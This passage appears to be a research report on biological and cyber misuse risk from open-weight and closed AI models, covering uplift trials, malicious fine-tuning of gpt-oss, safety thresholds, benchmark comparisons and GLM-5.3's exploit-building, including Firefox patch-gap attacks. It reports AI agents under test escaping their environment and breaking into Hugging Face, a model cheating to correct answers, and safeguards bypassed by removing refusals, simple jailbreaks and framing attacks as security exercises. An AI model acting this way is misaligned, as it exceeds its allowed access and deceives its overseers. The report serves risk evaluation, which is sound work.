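Another core task required exact designs, and participants often failed it because the models gave them wrong ones. Better models could fix such errors even if participants' manual skills did not improve.

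Most novices still failed to complete the core tasks, even though Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to join the separate tasks into one continuous process. A real attacker would have to obtain a laboratory and materials and join the tasks together without attracting attention, but might keep trying for longer than eight weeks. So hands-on skill is probably one obstacle among several, and we cannot tell from these trials which of them stops the most people.

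### From closed models to older open ones

Nearly all of these trials used closed models. Their results still bear on older open-weight models, but positive and null results do so differently.

If a strong model gives people little help, a weaker one will probably not give them more. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the best models of mid-2025 probably did not triple novices' success at a typical laboratory task, so it would be surprising if Llama 2 did. This reasoning holds only if the trial could detect an effect and the stronger model did not refuse to help. RAND's study may not meet either condition, because it was small and its models kept refusing. An open-weight model with extra training in biology could also be an exception, although the extra training that Gopal and colleagues gave theirs made no difference.

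A positive result with a strong model doesn't show whether a weaker one would also help. People using Opus 4 wrote much better plans than people with only the internet, but this is not evidence about the open-weight models of 2023. The result becomes relevant once an open-weight model matches Opus 4 at the task.

Open-weight models have certainly caught up with the GPT-4 of 2023, so whatever small benefit it gave experts is now available without safeguards. If the lag is under a year, as Bengio and colleagues estimate from prominent benchmarks, open-weight models had caught up with the closed models of mid-2025 by the middle of 2026. But an open model can match a closed one on general benchmarks and still trail it in biology, so direct tests of open models in biology, such as those of OpenAI's gpt-oss, are better evidence.

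No trial has shown that the open-weight models of 2023 and 2024 gave a clear advantage over a search engine and a good textbook, but the evidence that they gave none is also thin. If they did add little, biology differs from bulk phishing, where an attacker refused by a new model could use an old one instead. Safeguards on later models could then have made a difference in biology, as long as no equally good model was available without safeguards.

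None of these trials measured how much a new model adds to what novices can already do with the web and the best undefended model. That would require a control group with access to both. The trial would also have to be much larger, because the difference between two models is usually smaller than the difference between a model and no model. Suppose that 12% of novices succeed with the undefended model and 17% with the new one. Researchers would need about 600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with the kind of statistical test that Hong and colleagues used.

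## gpt-oss and the biological and chemical thresholds of open models

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight language model, in two sizes with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company attacked the larger version before releasing it, to test what an attacker could do with it.

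Wallace and colleagues used a method they called malicious fine-tuning to study how capable someone trying to misuse gpt-oss could make it. They argue that the rate at which a released model refuses dangerous requests, which developers of open models often report, is weak evidence of the harm the model could do, because a determined attacker will alter it first.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

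The researchers first trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general science questions held up. They then trained one copy, which could use a web browser, to be as good as possible at biology, and another to be as good as possible at hacking. They assumed an attacker who knows machine learning well and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

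To judge the altered gpt-oss's absolute capability, OpenAI compared it with its closed model o3, which it had already judged to be below its danger threshold for biology. If the altered model did no better than o3, it was presumably below the threshold too. To judge what the release would add, OpenAI compared the altered model with three open-weight models of the time: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

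| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

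SecureBio ran four more tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for these tests.

Outscoring experts on a test is not enough to reach OpenAI's threshold. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about twice the experts' average, but OpenAI still placed it below the threshold. The altered gpt-oss fell short of the expert standard at finding errors in protocols, even after extra training in that skill.

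OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little to what open models could do in biology but would not significantly advance it. On most of the tests, some other open model scored about as high as gpt-oss did before the attack. Gpt-oss probably added even less than the scores suggest, because the researchers did not fine-tune the other models or give them the same tools, and an attacker could have done both. For the same reason, the study doesn't establish how dangerous open models already were, and a fine-tuned Kimi K2 might have beaten o3.

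After Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 practice hacking challenges, its score on professional-level ones rose only slightly, within the margin of error. Every version scored level with o3 or below it. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a series of steps, gpt-oss and o3 both failed every time unless they had hints. Removing refusals didn't help because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and stopping too early. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. That many attempts might be practical for someone with plenty of time to search published code for flaws, but not for an intruder trying to avoid detection.

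### Each release becomes part of the next baseline

OpenAI's comparison with existing open models faces the slippery-slope objection to marginal risk, which is that successive releases can each add little risk but together add a lot. Wallace and colleagues raise this objection themselves and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

gpt-oss has since become part of the baseline for judging newer open models. In November 2026 the developer Reflection AI released Beam, an open-weight model with about 500 billion parameters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with 12 other open models, including gpt-oss. Beam scored 61% on SecureBio's test of practical work with dangerous human pathogens, the highest of the 13. Reflection AI still rated its biological risk "Limited", the rating for a model that adds nothing material to comparable open models. GLM-5.2, from the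 Chinese company Z.ai, had scored 60.7%, so the rating fairly describes what Beam added. However, a model at any level of danger could receive the same rating if another open model were already as dangerous.

The objection is weaker against OpenAI's decision, because OpenAI also checked gpt-oss against a fixed standard. Its biology threshold measures a model's help relative to the tools available in 2021, so later AI releases cannot raise the baseline.

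### How developers define the thresholds

The leading American companies publish thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set the wording side by side. In simplified form, the thresholds for biology and chemistry are:

| Company | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Significantly helps, for example, expert-backed teams towards weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |
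| OpenAI | Gives novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production process without people |
| Google DeepMind | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | None published |

The lower thresholds mainly concern people who could not make a known weapon without a model's help. Most of the relevant information is published, so a model helps by finding it, explaining it and correcting mistakes. The upper thresholds concern people who are already skilled and want to make a new or far worse weapon. A model would have to contribute ideas or research that few experts could produce. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes one way this could happen, in which experts use AI agents to test many more designs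 than before.

A model that is very good at the first job may be little help with the second. An open model could therefore cross the lower threshold while safeguards on closed models still prevented the worst attacks.

### Crossed, or not ruled out

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model that Anthropic treated as reaching its lower threshold. OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent. Anthropic called its decision provisional and precautionary, and neither company said that a novice could now build a weapon. When OpenAI put GPT-5 in the same category as ChatGPT agent later that year, it said that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model belonged there.

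Little had changed by July 2026. *BioTIER* reports that Anthropic was applying the stronger protections to Claude Opus 4.8 and that OpenAI still classed GPT-5.5 as High, its name for the lower threshold. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 had not crossed the upper threshold. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro below its only threshold, though the model had set off an earlier alert and the company had added precautions.

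These judgements are less certain than they seem. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes even the lower threshold. It also admitted that "many models already" give the significant help described in its upper threshold, if the wording is read literally. Anthropic thinks this reading misses the danger it has in mind and expects to revise the wording. Anterola and colleagues tried to replace such wording with a numerical limit based on expected harm but found too little evidence to set one for biology. Most tests measure knowledge and planning, and there are no agreed tests for the later, physical stages of an attack.

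Some researchers do use numerical cut-offs. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) sets minimum likelihoods that an attack will succeed, based partly on records of past plots, and counts a model as below the threshold if the estimates for that model are lower. The cut-offs range from 4% to 55%, depending on the type of weapon and outcome. This makes the verdict easy to check, but its accuracy depends on the estimates.

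The gpt-oss study suggests a simpler criterion for open models. A threshold has not yet been crossed if the best open model, with its refusals removed and extra training for the task, still does worse than a closed model that is below the threshold. By this criterion, open models had fairly clearly not crossed OpenAI's lower threshold in August 2025, since the altered gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 or slightly worse. The criterion stops working once open models outperform every closed model below the threshold. If an open model matches a closed model that its developer treats as having crossed the threshold, both should get the same verdict, which so far has been that crossing "could not be ruled out".

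After this verdict, the developer of a closed model can add filters, monitor its users and keep selling it, while the developer of an open model can add only safeguards that users may remove. For the open developer, taking the doubt seriously may mean keeping the weights private. Open developers therefore have a strong incentive to treat a model as below the threshold if it has not been shown to cross it.

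### Open models against GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 is a useful reference because OpenAI treats it as High and SecureBio evaluated it with the same family of tests that Reflection AI used. The table compares the best open model on each test with a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 from April 2026 and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from June.

| Test | Expert reference | Best open model, November 2026 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
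|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 56.2% | about 60% |
| Dangerous human pathogens | 31% | 61.0% (Beam) | 64.7% | not given |
| Virology | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 52.0% | about 54% |
| Rare expert knowledge | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 53.2% | about 68% |

The scores for GPT-5.5 come from SecureBio, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The virology row is the weakest comparison, because the open models answered only text questions from a newer version of the test, while OpenAI's models also had to interpret images. The graders for the last test also differed between the two groups. Because of these differences, a gap of two or three points means little.

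Even allowing generously for this, open models have roughly caught up with GPT-5.5 on three of the four tests. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 have probably also matched ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, which are older than GPT-5.5 and which OpenAI classified just as cautiously. Claude Opus 4 is harder to place because it refused more than 90% of the pathogen questions and over half of the molecular biology questions.

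Other evaluators reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. The French non-profit SaferAI found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks, though these could serve harmful as well as legitimate ends.

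CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested, but CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct. The biology results therefore concern GLM-5.2's safeguards, not its knowledge of weapons.

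Open models refuse dangerous prompts less often than the most cautious closed models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models and reports that the best open one refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts. In Reflection AI's later tests on the same benchmark, Beam refused 64.6%, close to the 66% that SecureBio reports for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try to remove Beam's refusals through further training.

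The closed models lead most clearly on the hardest work. GPT-5.6 Sol scores about 20 points higher than Kimi K3 on rare expert knowledge. SecureBio's scientists judged that GPT-5.6 Sol gave "meaningful expert uplift" on tasks with both legitimate and harmful uses, although it still needed human judgement.

Open models do well at some practical computer work. In an exercise that required dividing a DNA sequence into pieces a laboratory could reassemble, GLM-5.2 and two other open models succeeded on every attempt they completed. In a harder exercise, about getting past the safety checks that DNA suppliers run, Kimi K3 had the highest average score among the open models, at only 46.2%. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards got past one commercial check on most attempts, though by a method SecureBio considers inconvenient for a real attacker.

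### Kimi K3 and ten novices

Reflection AI also ran a small trial comparing a new open model with an existing one. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a known pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, with no other sources. A specialist marked the plans against 14 criteria.

| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who scored zero | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
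| Average score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Highest score | not given | 56 |

One person accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's points. Without that person, the group's average would have been about 1.

Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material help, but the trial is much too small to establish that. Two of the ten people using Kimi K3 scored above zero, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The trial also had no group using only a search engine, so it cannot measure uplift over the web. An average is a poor summary of this kind of risk, because one capable attacker matters more than eight who fail. Someone without scientific training scored 56 after an afternoon with Kimi K3, and the trial does not show whether that person could have done so without it.

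Beam's low scores may partly reflect its refusals. OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals for testing, but Reflection AI does not describe doing the same for Beam's trial. If refusals did lower the scores, an attacker who removed them might do better than these novices did.

### Why general ability can mislead

A model can be excellent at mathematics and programming but have little knowledge of pathogens if its developer removed material about them from the training data. *The Open-Weight Problem* describes a study of such filtering, *Deep Ignorance*, in which researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data without hazardous biology. The models scored close to random guessing on questions about biological threats but kept their general abilities. They remained well below unfiltered models even after further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the missing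 material. The filtering added less than 1% to the cost of training.

Milder filtering may achieve little. OpenAI filtered some hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the data it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. Once neither model refused requests, they did about equally well in biology. The researchers find this somewhat reassuring, since it may mean that an attacker would gain little by restoring the biology data.

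*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that fine-tuning can sometimes quickly restore the knowledge that filtering excluded from specialised models trained on biological sequences.

General benchmarks therefore cannot show whether an open model has reached a biological threshold. CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 would have been weak evidence by itself, because Z.ai might have filtered its training data. GLM-5.2 scored 56.4% on the virology questions, which shows that it does have virology knowledge.

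### A lower threshold for open models

In November 2026 Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, and the research organisation Concordia AI proposed that an open model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of capability, as released, than a closed one. Tse and colleagues, who wrote the proposal, argue that users can make an open model more capable after release, that more kinds of attacker can get hold of it, and that nobody can monitor or withdraw it.

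The first reason is sound if developers test only the model they release. Suppose a closed model counts as dangerous at a score of 60, and an attacker can add 10 points to an open model by altering it. The open model should then count as dangerous at 50. But the right allowance varies widely between tasks. On OpenAI's long questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused, while the altered version beat the expert standard of 20%. In hacking, altering it made almost no difference. Developers would do better to alter the model and measure the result, as Tse and colleagues also recommend. The measured score then already includes what an attacker could add, so the developer should not also lower the threshold.

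The greater number of attackers is a separate reason, and it holds even for a model that nobody can improve. Anterola and colleagues express it by multiplying the expected harm from a model by a factor for how widely people can use it:

expected harm from a release = exposure × expected harm with public hosted access.

Exposure is 1 for a hosted model that is open to the public, lower for one limited to approved users, and possibly above 1 for an open model. If a society tolerates 10 units of expected harm a year from AI in biology, a hosted model that would cause 6 units is acceptable. If publishing the weights triples exposure, the same model would cause 18 units and would not be acceptable. This example supports a lower threshold for open models, but the factor of three is invented. Anterola and colleagues say their factors for hacking are also assumptions.

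Tse and colleagues do not give a number either. They recommend an overall judgement that also considers how well society can absorb the harm, which leaves a developer a lot of room to approve its own model. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web.

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, both open models from 2026, roughly match GPT-5.5 on most of SecureBio's biology knowledge tests, and OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. Under the proposal, any allowance for openness would put both models over that threshold, and probably Beam as well. Reflection AI looked at much the same scores and rated Beam "Limited".

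Both verdicts can be right. Beam may be dangerous enough to cross an absolute threshold and still give attackers almost nothing they could not get from Kimi K3, in which case withholding it would have prevented little. A lower threshold would have prevented more if it had stopped the first open model to reach that level and other developers had followed the same rule. Stopping the first model could still work at the upper threshold, which no open model appears to have reached.

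### Where open models stood in late 2026

Open models have reached the following levels in biology:

- They answer difficult written questions better than the expert references, including questions about practical work with dangerous pathogens. All 13 models that Reflection AI tested passed the expert reference on the pathogen test, gpt-oss among them.
- The best of them roughly match GPT-5.5 on most of these tests. Whatever reasons OpenAI had for treating GPT-5.5 as reaching the lower threshold therefore apply to Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 too, and an attacker can remove the refusals from an open model.

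Several things remain uncertain:

- Nobody has shown that a novice could make a known biological weapon with any of these models. The doubt is the same as for closed models.
- The ceiling of the newest open models is unclear, because the published biology scores for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 come from the models as released. Malicious fine-tuning might raise them.
- Chemistry has had much less attention. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to chemical weapons, the open models in Reflection AI's comparison scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, where guessing would give 25%. GLM-5.3 did best. The test covers background knowledge and leaves out the most sensitive material, so a high score doesn't show that a model could help someone make a weapon. The companies' thresholds cover both fields, but most of the evidence behind them concerns biology.
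- These results say little about small models. Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and Beam are far too large for an ordinary computer, so an attacker with only a laptop may have much less help available.

Open models appear not to have reached two further levels:

- They do not match the best closed models on rare expert knowledge, where Kimi K3 was about 20 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol.
- They have probably not crossed the upper threshold, for help towards new or far more destructive weapons. By July 2026 Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.8 did not cross it, and the best open models still trailed the leading closed ones at expert work. This conclusion is weaker than the one about gpt-oss in 2025, because no published study has altered the newest open models in the same way and compared them with a closed model below that threshold.

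## The months between Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

It is fairly clear when open models became dangerous for one kind of hacking, but nobody can say when they became dangerous in biology, if they have. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build working attacks on software without human help. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how the company kept the model off the market and gave it to selected defenders. On 28 August Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which could do much of the same work. The 143 days in between are the clearest example so far of an exclusive window, a period when only defended models are above the threshold.

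The threshold here is the ability to turn vulnerabilities into working exploits, which is narrower than "hacking". A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. Models before Mythos Preview were much better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, turned flaws it had found in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts.

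Two new academic benchmarks measured the change. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's results on both. ExploitBench consists of 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. Software awards up to 16 points per flaw, and full marks mean that the attacker can make V8 run any code. Mythos Preview received full marks on 21 flaws, while no other model did so on any flaw with the same harness. ExploitGym has 898 patched flaws in many programs. Within a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Anthropic ran its own models, but ExploitBench's creators checked the results.

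Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also calls Mythos Preview a big jump in exploiting flaws. Some of the tests first used to compare it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not show the difference because both models scored close to the maximum. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ranks both models among the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing.

Open models had not caught up by July. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. American and British government institutes then tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Kimi K3 got full marks on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, got full marks on an average of 20.

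### What defenders did with early access

Anthropic called its restricted release Project Glasswing and committed $100 million in usage credits to it, according to CSO Online (2026). Anthropic wanted defenders to secure important software before attackers had a similar model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in September, reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

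Turning that number into safer software is hard, because somebody has to confirm each flaw, fix it, publish the fix and get people to install it. Confirmation alone can shrink the total a great deal. In the research behind CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, people checked 759 crashes and confirmed only nine new vulnerabilities, as noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out. That was a different project, so the ratio does not carry over to Glasswing.

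Defenders might also have found some of the 10,000 flaws anyway. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos, and that the security company Aisle said its own AI system was beating Mythos in several tests. Those comparisons mostly concern finding flaws. Cheng and colleagues worried more about building complete attacks, at which Mythos Preview was far ahead.

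Restricting the model also left most defenders without it. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Hugging Face wanted AI help with its investigation, but safeguards on the leading American models got in the way, so it used GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 was a weaker model than Mythos Preview.

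On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 14 weeks later.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held the weights back. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company wanted about two weeks to finish security assessments and strengthen the safeguards, while selected partners used the model. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told them that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before.

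Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and expanded only the post-training, with longer and more varied practice tasks. In about two months, this raised the share of ExploitBench points from 24.4% to 54.4%. Z.ai said the hacking skills had developed faster than it expected. Defenders who estimated their head start from GLM-5.2's scores would have been surprised too, because extra post-training takes much less time than building a new model.

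GLM-5.3's safeguards included screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work and refusal training. Of these, only the refusal training carries over to downloaded copies, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people would modify or use the published model.

The refusals turned out to be weak. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had defended its own restricted release, so it had an interest in showing this contrast. But Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 also refused none of the hacking tasks that the security company Irregular gave it. An attacker who has the weights can remove the refusals anyway.

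KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German technology site's account of the release, notes that outsiders cannot judge what the two weeks achieved. They probably mattered more for the time they gave partners than for any hardening. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, so a partner who found a browser flaw on the first day could have gotten a fix to users before the weights came out. Much other software is updated too slowly for that. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, some in the Linux kernel.

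### Where GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview

Z.ai published its own scores for GLM-5.3 and for Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted successor to Mythos Preview. The scores for Mythos Preview in this table come from Cheng and colleagues and from gentic.news.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | not given | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench, share of points | 24.4% | 54.4% | 59.7% | 78.0% |
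| ExploitGym, exploits in two hours | 29 | 105 | 157 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, exploits in six hours | 39 | 130 | not given | 247 |

GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models at finding software flaws on CyberGym, though their scores on that benchmark are all close together (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6%). It came within about five percentage points of Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and produced two-thirds as many exploits as Mythos Preview on ExploitGym. Different companies ran these tests, so the gaps are approximate.

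GLM-5.3 was well behind the closed models from the same month at building exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5% on ExploitBench, close to Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 also gained less from extra time. With four more hours on ExploitGym, it built 25 more exploits, while Mythos 5 built 66 more.

Japan's AI Safety Institute nearly made the mistake of badly underestimating GLM-5.3 when it ran ExploitBench itself, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. In the first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, less than its predecessor. According to the logs, it had submitted nothing for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three settings in the harness, mostly affecting how the software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it, and the average rose to 8.34. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.22 in the same comparison.

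If the institute had stopped after the first run, it would have reported that GLM-5.3 was almost useless for building exploits. Attackers can adjust a harness too. As the institute warned, a low score under one set of conditions does not show that an open model lacks an ability.

In the corrected run, GLM-5.3 got full marks on seven flaws and Mythos Preview on 21. These counts exaggerate the difference, because GLM-5.3 had one attempt at each flaw and Mythos Preview had six, half of them with prompts about how to use its remaining time. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 three attempts and counted the best, for an average of about 9.8 points. Mythos Preview averaged 9.9 with prompts, but Cheng and colleagues describe that average as covering all trials, not just the best ones, so the gap between the models was probably larger than the difference between these averages. CAISI's assessment, published on 17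 September, ranked GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

GLM-5.3 was also much cheaper. The Japanese run cost about $679, or $17 per flaw. gentic.news reports a cost of $36,428 for Mythos Preview. Even if that sum covered all six attempts at every flaw, each attempt would have cost about $148, nearly nine times as much. An attacker with a fixed budget could partly make up for GLM-5.3's lower success rate by running it more often.

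All these benchmarks use known flaws, which a model may have seen in training. Irregular tested this by planting vulnerabilities in open-source code and asking GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, code the model had memorised contributed to the result. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so memorisation probably inflates all models' scores more than it distorts comparisons between them. A model that depends on memorisation would do worse on unfamiliar code, but this matters little for attacks on old, well-known flaws.

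Irregular's main evaluation was closer to a real intrusion. Its 13 scenarios, based partly on real incidents, required the model to get through a simulated network in several dependent stages. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular had first seen closed models begin to make this kind of progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The closed models' head start in multi-stage intrusions may therefore have begun four months before Mythos Preview.

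Fasano and colleagues likened GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview because both can build complete exploits on their own. The Japanese and American tests support this as a description of the kind of work GLM-5.3 can do, though it was probably somewhat less reliable. (On Epoch AI's combined hacking index it stood six to seven months behind closed models, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.)

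### Who can run GLM-5.3

eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives GLM-5.3's base model 700 billion parameters, while DeepLearning.AI and KIberblick give 753 billion. The size of the model's files confirms the higher figure. At full precision each parameter takes two bytes, so 753 billion parameters need 1,506 gigabytes, and the full version occupies 1,508. The lower figure is presumably rounded. Only about 40 billion parameters are active at a time, which makes the model faster to run, but users must still store all of them.

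Compressed versions need between 217 and 801 gigabytes, and the smallest loses a lot of quality. A 467-gigabyte version would just fit on a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory, which costs a little over €10,000. KIberblick describes hardware as the main barrier to running the model and the model as suited to hosting companies and firms with their own computing clusters.

Hardware requirements stop fewer attackers than they might seem to, because attackers can rent access to a model. KIberblick itself notes that anyone who could afford the machine could also have paid $20 for a hosted service. Attackers can also steal computing power. Japan's AI Safety Institute cites a reported case in which attackers installed an open-weight model in a cloud account they had taken over. A person with modest equipment can therefore still use GLM-5.3, even though it is a large model.

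### Six Firefox releases

In October, researchers at Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on current software. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how they used it to attack Firefox through the "patch gap".

When Mozilla fixes a flaw in its open-source browser, Firefox, the fix appears in the public code before users receive the update. This delay is called the patch gap. A skilled reader can tell from the fix where the flaw was, and everyone still using the old version remains exposed. Working backwards from a fix to an exploit used to take a lot of time and expertise, so few attackers did it.

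GLM-5.3 built a working attack on each of the six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public at the time. Each attack was a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer, and each cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12. They presented the work to the model as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped them.

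The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic test environment, so the six successes cost an average of more than $16,000 each. A criminal might need less preparation, or might waste more money. Even $16,000 is cheap for an attack on a browser with 200 million users, though the attacker must still get people to visit the page.

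Attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. They expect the fix to make similar later attacks harder.

The patch gap also complicates the benefit of early access. Projects such as Glasswing produce more repairs, and each published repair gives attackers a clue they can use until users have the update. Suppose a repair is public for seven days before the update arrives, and an exploit takes two days to build. Attackers then have five days to use it. If the developer shortens the gap to three days, attackers have one day. Ament and colleagues recommend shipping repairs faster and keeping them private until they are ready to go out.

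### Chrome held

The same researchers spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome, and none succeeded. They do not treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open model might have worked.

The team, the model and the rough budget were the same for Firefox and Chrome, so the ability an attack requires depends on the target software as well as the kind of attack. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 was above the threshold for Firefox and, as far as anyone had shown, below it for Chrome. A claim that open models "have reached the hacking threshold" is therefore unclear unless it names the target.

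In seven of the Japanese tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 took control of V8, which is part of Chrome. The tests ran old versions of V8 by itself. A complete browser has further protections around it, and the institute cautioned that success against V8 alone does not mean an attacker can get past them.

Closed models may also have stayed ahead for longer on closed-source software. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can reverse-engineer Windows patches, which Microsoft releases only as compiled code. Ament and colleagues had not tried this with open-weight models.

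Defenders also have some control over thresholds that depend on the target. Mozilla's repair on 27 October probably made Firefox harder to attack with any model, including those already on attackers' machines.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers used software that was built for authorised security testing and directs an AI model through the steps of an intrusion. They combined it with cheap open models or with access to hosted models from illegal resellers.

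The published accounts do not establish a connection between the rise since September and the weights released on 28 August.

| Event | AI involved, according to reports | Model named |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face, July | Agents that OpenAI was testing | OpenAI's models |
| Attack on Taiwan's government, August | Open-source AI agents | None |
| Breach of the European Commission, October | Artex, an attack framework | None |
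| Rise in attacks that the NCSC observed | Frameworks with open or resold models | None |
| Suspected theft from the crypto exchange Binance, October | None established | None |

The only breach here that anyone has tied to a particular company's models was a testing accident involving closed models. Researchers reported the Taiwan attack before GLM-5.3's weights were public. Artex is a harness that can run with more than one model, so naming it does not identify the model.

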